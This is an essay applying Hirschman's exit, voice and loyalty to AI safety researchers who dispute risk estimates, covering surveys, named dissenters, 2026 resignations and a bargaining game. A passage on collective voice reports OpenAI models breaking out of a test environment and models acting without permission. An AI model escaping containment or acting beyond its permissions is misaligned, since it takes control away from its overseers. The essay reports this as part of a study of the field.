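# Exit, voice and loyalty among researchers who dispute AI risk estimates

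## What are exit, voice and loyalty, and how do they apply to AI safety?

The economist Albert O. Hirschman used the terms exit, voice and loyalty to describe how people respond to an organisation that disappoints them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he pointed out that an unhappy customer or member has two main options, which are to leave (exit) or to try to change things (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the group, influences which one she chooses. Hirschman wrote about firms, political parties and states, and later scholars applied his terms to trade unions, emigration and romantic relationships.

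An AI safety researcher faces the same choice when she comes to think that her colleagues have misjudged the risk. She may believe that a catastrophe is much less likely than they suppose, or much more likely, and in either case she can resign, argue, or keep quiet. Together, many such choices affect what the field believes, because a view is unlikely to persuade researchers if none of their colleagues will defend it.

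Hirschman thought that any organisation will now and then perform worse than it could, and that managers can repair many of these lapses if they learn of them in time. Exit is one way for them to learn. Customers stop buying, revenue drops, and managers look for the cause. Leaving takes little effort and requires no explanation, so a manager can see from falling sales that something is wrong but has to guess what. Exit also works only with the right mixture of customers. A firm needs some alert ones, whose early departure warns managers of the problem, and some inert ones, whose continued custom gives it the money and time to recover.

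Voice is any attempt to change a group's conduct or views by arguing, in private or in public. Hirschman wrote that it can run "all the way from faint grumbling to violent protest". It takes more effort than leaving and achieves nothing unless someone listens, but it conveys the person's reasons. *Exit and voice*, Hirschman's 2008 dictionary entry, defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication, and notes that the two are not mutually exclusive. In his 1970 book, he had mostly expected less voice wherever exit is easy. He revised this view after the collapse of East Germany, where growing emigration in 1989 had driven people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

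Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, makes a member stay in an organization longer than its merits alone would justify. He did not think this foolish, because a loyal member tolerates a bad period in the hope of helping to end it, and while she stays she has a reason to speak up. Her threat to leave is also taken more seriously than a casual member's, because everyone knows she would rather stay.

### The Nigerian railways

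Hirschman got the idea for the book from a puzzle about freight in Nigeria. Farmers in the north grew peanuts some eight hundred miles from the ports. Railways are usually best at carrying bulky cargo over long distances, yet trucks were taking the business. Hirschman could find local reasons for the truckers' success, but he could not at first explain why the railway's managers went years without correcting their most obvious failings. They faced active competition, which is supposed to make managers fix such problems.

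Hirschman explained that when rail service got worse, the shippers hurt most by the delays switched to trucks. In a private firm, the lost revenue would have alarmed the managers, but the state owned this railway and its managers could trust the treasury to cover the deficit, so exit failed as a warning. Voice failed too, because the shippers most likely to complain had left, and those who remained minded the poor service less. He concluded that the trucks had made reform less likely, because a railway monopoly would have forced the angriest customers to stay and complain.

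Hirschman was interpreting a single case. He could observe the bad service, the trucks and the subsidy, but he inferred, plausibly, that the shippers who left would have been the loudest critics.

He drew two general claims from it. The first is that the members who care most about quality tend to leave first when quality falls. In an invented example, two families each pay a school 50 a year. The first family thinks good teaching is worth 100, and the second thinks it is worth 60. An equally good school nearby charges 70. If their school raises its fee to 65, the second family withdraws, because the fee is more than the teaching is worth to it. The first family stays, because it still gains 35 and would gain only 30 at the other school. If the fee instead stays at 50 and the teaching gets worse, the first family notices everything and now values the school at only 55. The second family hardly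 notices and values it at 58. The first family now gains only 5, so it moves to the other school, where it gains 30. The second family still gains 8 and stays. The school therefore loses the people who would have made the best critics when quality falls, whereas a price rise drives out those who cared least about quality.

The claim holds only where the leaver considers the alternative better than what she leaves, a condition that people who use the claim often forget. If the only other school in the example were cheap and dreadful, the demanding family would stay to the end and complain throughout. Hirschman thought that captive members, those with nowhere else to go, could have a good deal of influence because they have every motive to make themselves heard. Standard models of elections implied the opposite, that a party can ignore its most committed supporters because they have no other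 party to vote for.

His second claim is that the owner of a "lazy monopoly", who wants a quiet life, may welcome a little competition because it draws away his most troublesome customers. Economists usually worry instead about a monopolist who squeezes his customers for all he can get. Hirschman saw the same pattern in politics. Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and he suggested that the region's generous right of asylum almost amounted to a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". Such an arrangement can last only if the critics have somewhere to go and the organisation's income doesn't depend much on whether they stay.

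### From bad service to disagreement

Decline is harder to define for a political party or a church than for a train service. Late trains are worse for every passenger, but members of a party or church want different things from it. If a party moves to the right, its left wing will see a decline where its right wing sees an improvement. In his seventh chapter, on loyalty, Hirschman replaced declining quality with a member's growing disagreement with the organisation's policies, which can occur without anything becoming worse by a neutral standard. He drew a curve showing how a loyal member's protest rises with her disagreement until she leaves.

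Exit, voice and loyalty can describe a dispute over beliefs because beliefs affect policy. A research organisation's view of how dangerous AI is shapes which projects it pays for, whom it hires and what it tells governments. Someone who rejects that view will eventually disagree with those policies. Even if the organisation stays the same, the disagreement can grow because she changes her mind, and her colleagues may not notice that she has.

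The exit, voice and loyalty scheme has a mixed record in research. Dowding, John and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed three decades of work and called the results "somewhat disappointing given the perceptiveness of the original insight". They blamed the scheme's apparent simplicity. In their view, exit, voice and loyalty each cover several different things, and until researchers separate these, they cannot derive testable hypotheses about how exit and voice affect each other.

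Two of the reviewers, Dowding and John, then tried to follow their own advice in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*. They divided exit from local public services into moving to another area, switching to a private provider, and switching between public providers. They divided voice into private complaint, voting and collective action, then derived seven hypotheses and tested them in an online survey of citizens. Their later book is based on a five-year panel study of British citizens. Simmons reviewed it in *Exits, Voices and Social Investment* and judged their extension of Hirschman's model a success. But Galvão de Almeida observed in *Against a voiceless world* that although many people read Hirschman's model, economists ignored it and no paradigm developed around it.

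These studies concern schools, councils and public services, where people mostly agree on what good service looks like. They offer little direct evidence about researchers who disagree over a probability. Hirschman's claims are best treated as guesses about where to look. Dowding and colleagues' advice to separate the kinds of exit and voice applies fully here.

### The AI safety field and its risk estimates

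The AI safety field consists of the researchers, organisations and funders whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Some researchers work on safety teams at companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work in non-profit research groups, universities or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Their work ranges from experiments on how models behave to proposals for regulation.

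Much of the field grew out of two overlapping movements, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways to do it. The rationalist community formed around writings on how to reason better, above all those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was also among the first to argue at length that a machine much smarter than humans could destroy humanity. Members of both movements write on shared public websites, chiefly LessWrong, the EA Forum and the more technical AI Alignment Forum, where readers vote posts and comments up or down. A good part of the field's debate takes place on these sites rather than in journals.

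Among other things, they argue about risk estimates. A risk estimate, often called p(doom) in the field, is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It means little unless one knows which outcome and period it refers to. Two researchers with quite different views may both say that their p(doom) is 10 per cent, if one means human extinction by 2100 and the other means humanity's permanent loss of control within ten years.

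Each group within the field has a prevailing estimate, which is the range of estimates common among the people who work there. A dissenter is a researcher whose estimate is clearly outside that range. Lower-risk dissenters are below it and higher-risk dissenters are above it. Whether someone is a dissenter therefore depends on the group. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction this century at 20 per cent could count as an alarmist in one office and as complacent in another.

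### Leaving, arguing and saying nothing

A dissenter in AI safety can leave at least three different things. She can leave her employer for a similar job at another organisation in the field. She can leave the field, for instance for ordinary software work or an unrelated science. And she can leave the community around the field, meaning the friends, forums and events of effective altruism and the rationalists. Leaving one does not always mean leaving the others. An engineer may give up safety research but still spend her weekends with the people who do it, or she may keep her research job and cut ties with the movement. The word "left" is therefore too vague to describe a critic's departure. Even a critic who leaves all three still lives in the world whose safety is in dispute, a difficulty that Hirschman discussed under the heading of public goods.

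Voice also takes many forms. A dissenter can raise her doubts with a manager, circulate a memo, publish a long post on LessWrong, write an academic paper, enter a contest for criticism, or talk to a journalist. She can still use voice after leaving the group she criticises. She may dispute the risk estimate itself, an argument behind it, or a policy that follows from it. If she persuades her team to drop a project by arguing that the threat it addresses is far-fetched, she has used voice successfully, even if no colleague revises a probability estimate.

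In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman called exit and voice the two main "activist" reactions to discontent, which leaves room for passive ones, such as staying and saying nothing. Psychologists who studied unhappy couples included passive reactions in their model. Rusbult and Zembrodt (1983) reported two studies that supported four responses, sorted by whether they were active or passive and constructive or destructive. Voice was active and constructive, while exit was active and more destructive. The passive responses were "loyalty", which meant waiting for things to improve, and neglect, which meant letting the relationship deteriorate. The split between active and passive was clearer in the first study than in the second. Loyalty in this model is a kind of behaviour, whereas Hirschman's loyalty is an attachment that may lead to different kinds of behaviour. Hirschman's sense is more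 useful for AI safety, and "silence" is a better word for staying while keeping one's disagreement to oneself.

The four responses apply reasonably well to the workplace. In *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, Rusbult and Lowery applied them to a 1979 survey of United States federal employees. Employees who were more satisfied with their jobs and had invested more in them tended towards voice and patient waiting, while less satisfied and less invested employees tended towards exit and neglect. Only part of this carries over to AI safety, because disputing a risk estimate is different from being unhappy with a job. A researcher can like her work and her colleagues very much and still believe that they have the main estimate wrong. But the survey does suggest that someone who has put years of effort into an organisation will be slower to leave or to stop caring.

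It is hard to tell why a dissenter stays silent. A researcher who thinks AI risk is lower than her colleagues believe may be waiting for better evidence before she speaks. She may have stopped caring about the question but kept her job. Or she may be silent out of loyalty, because her colleagues would see open doubt as a betrayal. Critics of Hirschman have raised this last possibility against his assumption that loyalty encourages voice. In each case she keeps working on an agenda whose premise she does not share, and a colleague counting the agenda's supporters will include her.

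### Where the comparison breaks down

The Nigerian railway's managers could see freight revenue fall in their accounts, even if the treasury spared them from acting on it. An epistemic community, meaning a group whose main product is shared belief and the reasons for it, has no sales figures. If five researchers who think the danger is small take jobs elsewhere, no published number falls. Their employer will notice, but people also resign over pay, a partner's career or a bad manager, and a resignation alone doesn't show whether the reason was a dispute about risk. Exit already gives a firm little information, and it gives a field even less. If anything, the researchers who remain will find that they agree with one another more than before, and this will feel to them like progress.

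The other, more serious difference is that a researcher who disagrees may be wrong. A shipper whose peanuts arrive three weeks late is right about the delay, but a researcher who thinks that her colleagues overstate the risk of extinction tenfold may have made a mistake. Hirschman could treat the loss of the most demanding customers as a loss to the organisation because they were best placed to see a real decline. The members who disagree most about a probability are not necessarily the best judges of it. A geology department is no worse off when a colleague who believes that the earth is six thousand years old resigns, and it would be odd to redesign the department to keep him.

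A research community therefore needs to hear well-founded objections before the people who hold them leave, but keeping dissenters is not valuable in itself. The community cannot tell in advance which objections are well-founded. Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction against past cases, as one can check a weather forecaster's predictions, and a dissenter who thinks the risk is lower can go for years, as can the colleagues she disputes, without an event that settles the matter. A dissenter who turns out to be wrong may still have done some good if she forced the others to explain their beliefs. Whether she did depends on how well she argued and whether they answered her.

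## Who has disputed the prevailing estimates, and did they leave or argue?

A 10 per cent estimate of the risk from AI is ordinary in one group of AI researchers and far from typical in another. The largest survey of machine learning researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its newest figures date from December 2024, but it published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents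 gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

These numbers are uncertain. Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts drew on. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Nolan (2026) recalled in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the typical respondent in the 2022 round gave 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, but 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so it cannot be the more likely of the two.

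The AI safety field has no survey of that size. The nearest recent one covers 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, and agreed to publish their answers. In February 2026 the organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already largely agreed with one another, and a member of the survey team accepted this as a fair description of an event about existential risk.

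A researcher who estimates 10 per cent is therefore at the median of the AI Impacts sample but in the lowest quarter at the summit. The gap between the two groups is probably wider than the medians suggest, because the summit's question covers only the period to 2100, while the AI Impacts question, at least in its general form, has no deadline.

The same researcher could seem alarmist in other groups. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In May and June 2026 the median expert gave this a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. This outcome differs from the other two because it excludes a loss of control without deaths and includes disasters that most people survive. *Views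 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher median answer, between 40 and 60 per cent, among people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard and answered before anyone had spoken.

Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists second-hand figures that range from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's figure is above 95 per cent. The definitions of "doom" behind these figures vary, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

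### Why the estimates differ

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 replied, two thirds of them academics. He asked how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their answers fell into two loose clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. This is a modest threshold, so the clusters describe tendencies,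 and many people will hold some beliefs from each.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Sixty-three per cent of the whole sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. It is the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concluded that safety researchers should begin by explaining their concepts better. That may be right, but the correlation could equally well arise because people who find the idea of an AI catastrophe silly don't read about it, while people who find it frightening read a great deal.

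Field's figures for safety researchers need particular caution. Their average response to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But every average he reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the figures are based on only seven people, and most of the safety researchers he surveyed came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

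In the full sample, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. Someone can think that a danger is exaggerated and still think it deserves work. A person who holds both views has a reason to stay in the AI safety field while disputing its prevailing estimate.

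People who know the arguments about AI risk well still disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk into chains of premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a sample of researchers, and the reasons they give on air may not be the ones that moved them. Still, if the dispute is about forecasts and causes, evidence and argument could in principle narrow it, which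 gives dissenters a reason to speak up. However, Koçak and her co-authors mention an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little agreement.

Views also vary by workplace. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI could improve itself at an explosive rate. Company researchers may know something that academics do not, or companies may attract people who already expect fast progress. Either way, the prevailing view differs between the two groups, so a researcher who moves from a university to an AI company can become a dissenter, or stop being one, while holding the same view.

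### Lower-risk dissenters who argued

The best-known lower-risk dissenters inside the field have mostly attacked the arguments for a high estimate, in public, and left nothing.

Ben Garfinkel worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that did much to make AI risk a respectable subject. In 2018 he gave a talk at an effective altruism conference called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?", and in 2020 he explained his doubts on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the same movement. He thought the classic arguments relied too heavily on a sudden jump from modest AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI. They also relied on the idea that engineers add a system's abilities and goals separately, whereas in machine learning the same training shapes both. Garfinkel complained that the movement was directing careers and money based on arguments that hardly anyone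 had examined closely, but he did not conclude that people should stop working on AI risk. The response was largely friendly. 80,000 Hours, which advises people to work on AI risk, gave him hours to make his case, readers questioned him on the EA Forum, and he went on to direct the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the field's main policy institutes.

Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts surveys, published "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" in October 2022. The long post reconstructs the standard argument and then looks for weaknesses in it. The argument is that if people build superhuman AI, some of it will pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and superhuman systems with bad goals will probably make the future bad. Grace questioned each step. A system can be somewhat goal-directed without pursuing a goal to the point of catastrophe. Its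 values might be close enough to human values to be tolerable, much as image generators learn to produce convincing human faces although no engineer has written down what a face is. And a system cleverer than any one person may still be unable to overpower a society that has useful machines of its own. She added that the same argument would seem to prove that large corporations must already have destroyed us, since they too are more capable than any individual and do not share all our goals.

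Two alignment researchers, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, soon answered Grace's objections one by one on the field's forums. Grace counts only with a qualification among the dissenters who think the risk is lower. She disputed how much the standard argument proves, which leaves open whether its conclusion is true, and two months later she published an essay urging her colleagues to take the idea of slowing AI down more seriously.

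Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed the prevailing estimates in "AI is easy to control", a November 2023 essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Belrose worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, at the research group EleutherAI, and Pope was a doctoral student who had already published a long rebuttal of Yudkowsky on LessWrong. They argued that developers have far more control over an AI system than parents or governments have over a person, because developers can read and alter every number in the network, reward or penalise any behaviour, and test the system as often as they like in situations they design. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher with a much higher estimate, replied within days. He welcomed the essay as a serious contribution and accepted some of what it said about present language models. But he doubted that future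 systems would be trained in the same way, and he pointed out that even a working method of control doesn't protect against people who choose not to use it.

The field gave the dissenters serious attention in all three cases. This is to its credit, but it does not show that anyone lowered an estimate as a result. Some people with low estimates have instead chosen to leave, including the founders of Mechanize, who left the research institute Epoch AI to start a company that aims to automate work.

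### Higher-risk dissenters who stayed in the field

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are further from the summit's median than Garfinkel or Grace, and on the opposite side of it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is its argument, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* notes. They hold that AI will not stop at the human level, that the goals engineers try to instil in training will not last once a system can rewrite itself, and that nobody can tell what a trained network plans to do by inspecting it.

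MIRI's leaders run their own organization, so they had no employer to leave, but they did give up a line of work. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it no longer expected technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, to succeed in time, and that it would focus on persuading the public and governments to halt AI development. This is better described as a change of audience than as a departure. Yudkowsky had spent years arguing with other safety researchers, and in June 2022 he posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum a list of more than forty reasons to expect disaster.

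Paul Christiano, then among the most respected alignment researchers, answered that list in the same month. He agreed that AI could permanently disempower humanity and that the world was not prepared. But he thought Yudkowsky was far too confident, and he rejected the idea that researchers can learn nothing useful from weaker systems before they face a dangerous one. Christiano was the more optimistic of the two, though his own figure in *The AI Risk Spectrum* is 46 per cent, which most machine learning researchers would find startling.

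### Disputes over conduct

Jacob Coxon's resignation is the most famous departure of 2026. His own statement does not support the common claim that he left because he thought the risk was higher than his colleagues did, at least with regard to his last employer.

Coxon had worked for three years on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage in building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his statement that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He said neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first".

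His former colleagues confirmed what he had said about belief. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both men stayed at Anthropic, which Hubinger said was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Coxon and Hubinger therefore roughly agreed on the size of the danger but disagreed about whether Anthropic was responding to it acceptably.

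Hubinger's figure resembles the AI Impacts median of 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment at any time, but it expresses much more alarm because it covers only extinction and only ten years. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* made clear that this was his personal view and not an official Anthropic estimate, and he later called the risk from today's models low. If Marks is right about senior staff, an estimate that would place a machine learning professor among the worried is close to the standard view at Anthropic, though nobody has published a survey of its staff to check.

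Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He left after four months, two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. This made it harder to dismiss him as promoting his own stock, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He used his departure to argue for change, asking the researchers who remained to call for different conditions. He also wanted companies to coordinate and perhaps limit further increases in capability for a time.

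The replies were numerous and often beside the point. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Many commentators were more interested in motives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that they treated Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the agreement of Coxon's colleagues more shocking than his resignation. He had a point, since a senior employee who shares the alarm but keeps working is harder to understand than the familiar case of an employee who quits.

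The resignations of February 2026 were not disputes over a risk estimate either. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote in his public letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. He gave no probability and did not say that his colleagues' estimates were wrong. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because it had begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT, an objection that does not depend on the chance of extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, is a mixed case. His risk estimate was well above that of most people in the industry, but he said he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

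In practice the two kinds of dispute overlap, because a given policy looks more reckless to someone with a higher estimate of the risk. But the estimate alone does not determine whether that person leaves. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, which the non-profit Palisade Research published in September 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought that AI development needs real government oversight. Neither was mainly disagreeing with colleagues about a number. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious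 of what she said because an AI company was paying her.

### Collective voice

Between the resignations of February and September, many employees tried voice without exit. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly broke out of a closed test environment, staff of several leading companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, while Nolan counted more than 1,300.

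Signing a joint letter takes less personal sacrifice than resigning, and a letter is harder to dismiss as one person's grievance. But readers can learn less from it about what each signer believes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could sign next to someone who puts it at 60, provided both want the government to be able to slow AI development. The signers were addressing a government, and they included founders and chief scientists. Several could have changed their own company's policy without the government's help, so the letter is hard to describe as dissent within the companies.

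Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the growing concern, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter rather than the incidents. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind who puts the chance of extinction at about a half, thought even this was too little, because in his view any of the companies could stop unilaterally.

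### The people missing from the list

A researcher's estimate affects whether anyone hears of her departure, so these cases cannot show that researchers with low estimates argue while those with high estimates resign. Someone who believes that her employer is risking everyone's life has an urgent reason to announce that she is leaving. A researcher who has decided that the danger is small has no such reason, so she leaves without press coverage for a job she thinks more useful and tells her friends that she wanted a change.

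Researchers who stay and say nothing are even harder to find. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their private fears when they speak to the press. If so, some higher-risk views are also missing from the public record. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, most of those who accepted had something to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. At the February summit, the lowest published estimate was 5 per cent. Perhaps nobody there would have said 1 per cent, as Belrose and Pope did, or perhaps someone with that view declined to have the answer published or was never invited.

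Nobody can calculate from the public cases what share of dissenters leave, argue or keep quiet. That would require a list of researchers and their estimates, made before any of them decided what to do, and a record of where each was some years later.

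## When does a dissenter leave, and when does she argue?

Hirschman thought that a dissatisfied member's choice between leaving and arguing depends on how willing she is to give up a sure alternative for an uncertain improvement, and on how much influence she believes she has. He set out both factors in his third chapter and added in the seventh that loyalty affects each. A member who is attached to an organisation will accept worse odds of improving it and will often look for ways to become influential there.

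Suppose a researcher wants her employer to drop a policy, and she values success at 100 and a job offer from another organisation at 40. If the offer lapses while she argues, she should take it unless she thinks her chance of success is better than 40 per cent. If she would also give up 10 to avoid the time and bad feeling of arguing, she needs a chance above 50 per cent. But if the offer stays open, she can argue first and leave if she fails, and then a chance of about 17 per cent is enough. Hirschman noticed that a member who argues can still leave later, but one who has left can no longer argue as a member, so leaving is often a last resort.

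Hirschman expected more voice from members with bargaining weight, such as a customer who buys a large share of a firm's output. The leader of a well-known safety team is in a similar position, while a new engineer in a company of thousands is not. But a researcher's choice depends on how much influence she thinks she has, which she can easily misjudge. Someone who has watched her colleagues dismiss the same objection for years may not notice that they have become more willing to hear it.

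### A game between a researcher and her managers

Whether arguing is worthwhile also depends on how the managers will respond. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) therefore turns Hirschman's scheme into a game between a citizen and a government. It begins after the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen. In an AI safety organisation, the players could be a researcher and her managers, who have adopted a policy based on a risk estimate that she rejects. A reversal would be worth 1 to her, and keeping the policy is worth 1 to them.

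The researcher moves first. She can leave, stay silent (which Clark and his co-authors call loyalty) or argue. If she argues, the managers either give way or ignore her. If they ignore her, she then leaves or stays. The outcome depends on three numbers. E is what leaving is worth to her if staying silent under the policy counts as 0. L is what the managers gain by keeping her. c is what she loses by arguing, including her time and any damage to her relationship with her boss. L and c are always above zero, but E can be negative.

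| What happens | Researcher's payoff | Managers' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| She argues and they give way | 1 − c | L |
| She argues, they ignore her and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She argues, they ignore her and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Both players can look ahead, so we can solve the game by starting with the last decision and working backwards. Suppose two researchers, Maria and Joan, have the same objection. Keeping either of them is worth 1.5 to the managers, and arguing would lower either one's payoff by 0.3. Maria has a good outside offer, so her E is 0.4. Joan has none and would lose by leaving, so her E is −0.2.

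If Maria argued and the managers ignored her, she would leave, because leaving would then give her 0.1 in total and staying would give her −0.3. The managers would keep their policy, which is worth 1 to them, but lose Maria, who is worth 1.5, so they would give up the policy to keep her. Maria can foresee this, so she argues, which gives her 0.7, compared with 0.4 for leaving without arguing and 0 for staying silent.

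If the managers ignored Joan, she would stay, because staying would leave her with −0.3 and leaving with −0.5. They would ignore her, because keeping both Joan and the policy is worth 2.5 to them, while giving way would leave them with 1.5. Joan can foresee this too, so she stays silent rather than lose 0.3 by arguing and gain nothing. Her objection and her value to the managers are the same as Maria's, and the two women differ only in the job offer.

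A job offer alone is not enough, however. Suppose keeping Maria is worth only 0.6 to the managers. They would rather lose her than the policy, so they would ignore her objections. Maria leaves without arguing, because 0.4 at once is better than 0.1 after a futile dispute. She may also leave without arguing if her offer is extremely good. If it is worth 0.8 and the managers again value her at 1.5, they would give way if she argued, but she leaves because winning the argument would bring her only 0.7.

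The managers therefore give way only to a dissenter whom they need more than the policy (L above 1) and who would gain by leaving (E above 0). She will argue only if her offer is worth no more to her than a successful argument (E at most 1 − c).

This makes it hard to judge a researcher's influence from her behaviour. If Maria leaves without a word, her colleagues cannot tell whether the managers would have listened to her. Nor can they tell from Joan's silence whether the managers need her, since the managers would ignore her either way. Clark and colleagues also warn against treating silence as contentment, because a dissatisfied citizen who expects to fail also stays silent.

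In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit at all. It leaves the benefit alone if it needs the citizen and she could credibly leave, because if it took the benefit, it would have to give it back or lose her. So the most powerful members have the least need to argue. An AI company's managers might never propose a policy that would drive out a star researcher, and nobody outside the company would see her influence.

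Managers sometimes ignore complaints. This cannot happen in the basic game, because nobody there goes to the trouble of making an argument she knows she will lose. Clark and his co-authors attribute these cases to uncertainty. A researcher may argue because she believes her managers need her, then find out that they don't. Managers may also mistakenly ignore a researcher because they don't know she has a job offer.

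Voice can be very effective when managers need the people who threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. The employees were not disputing a risk estimate, but unlike Joan, they had leverage, because the company could hardly have continued without them.

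The game suits a dispute over policy better than a dispute over belief. In the game, an argument works only as a threat to leave, because the players learn nothing from each other's reasons. In a research group, someone may point out that an experiment does not support the conclusion her colleagues drew from it, and they may accept this simply because she is right. Joan could win this way without a job offer.

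Clark and his co-authors also reject Hirschman's view that captive members can be influential. In their game, a member who cannot leave has no influence. But this result depends partly on an assumption that her protest harms the government equally whether or not it gives way. Hirschman had in mind a member who can keep complaining until she wins, so the managers can save themselves trouble by conceding. She would need stamina, since every round of complaint takes effort from her too.

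### Why exit should be possible but not too easy

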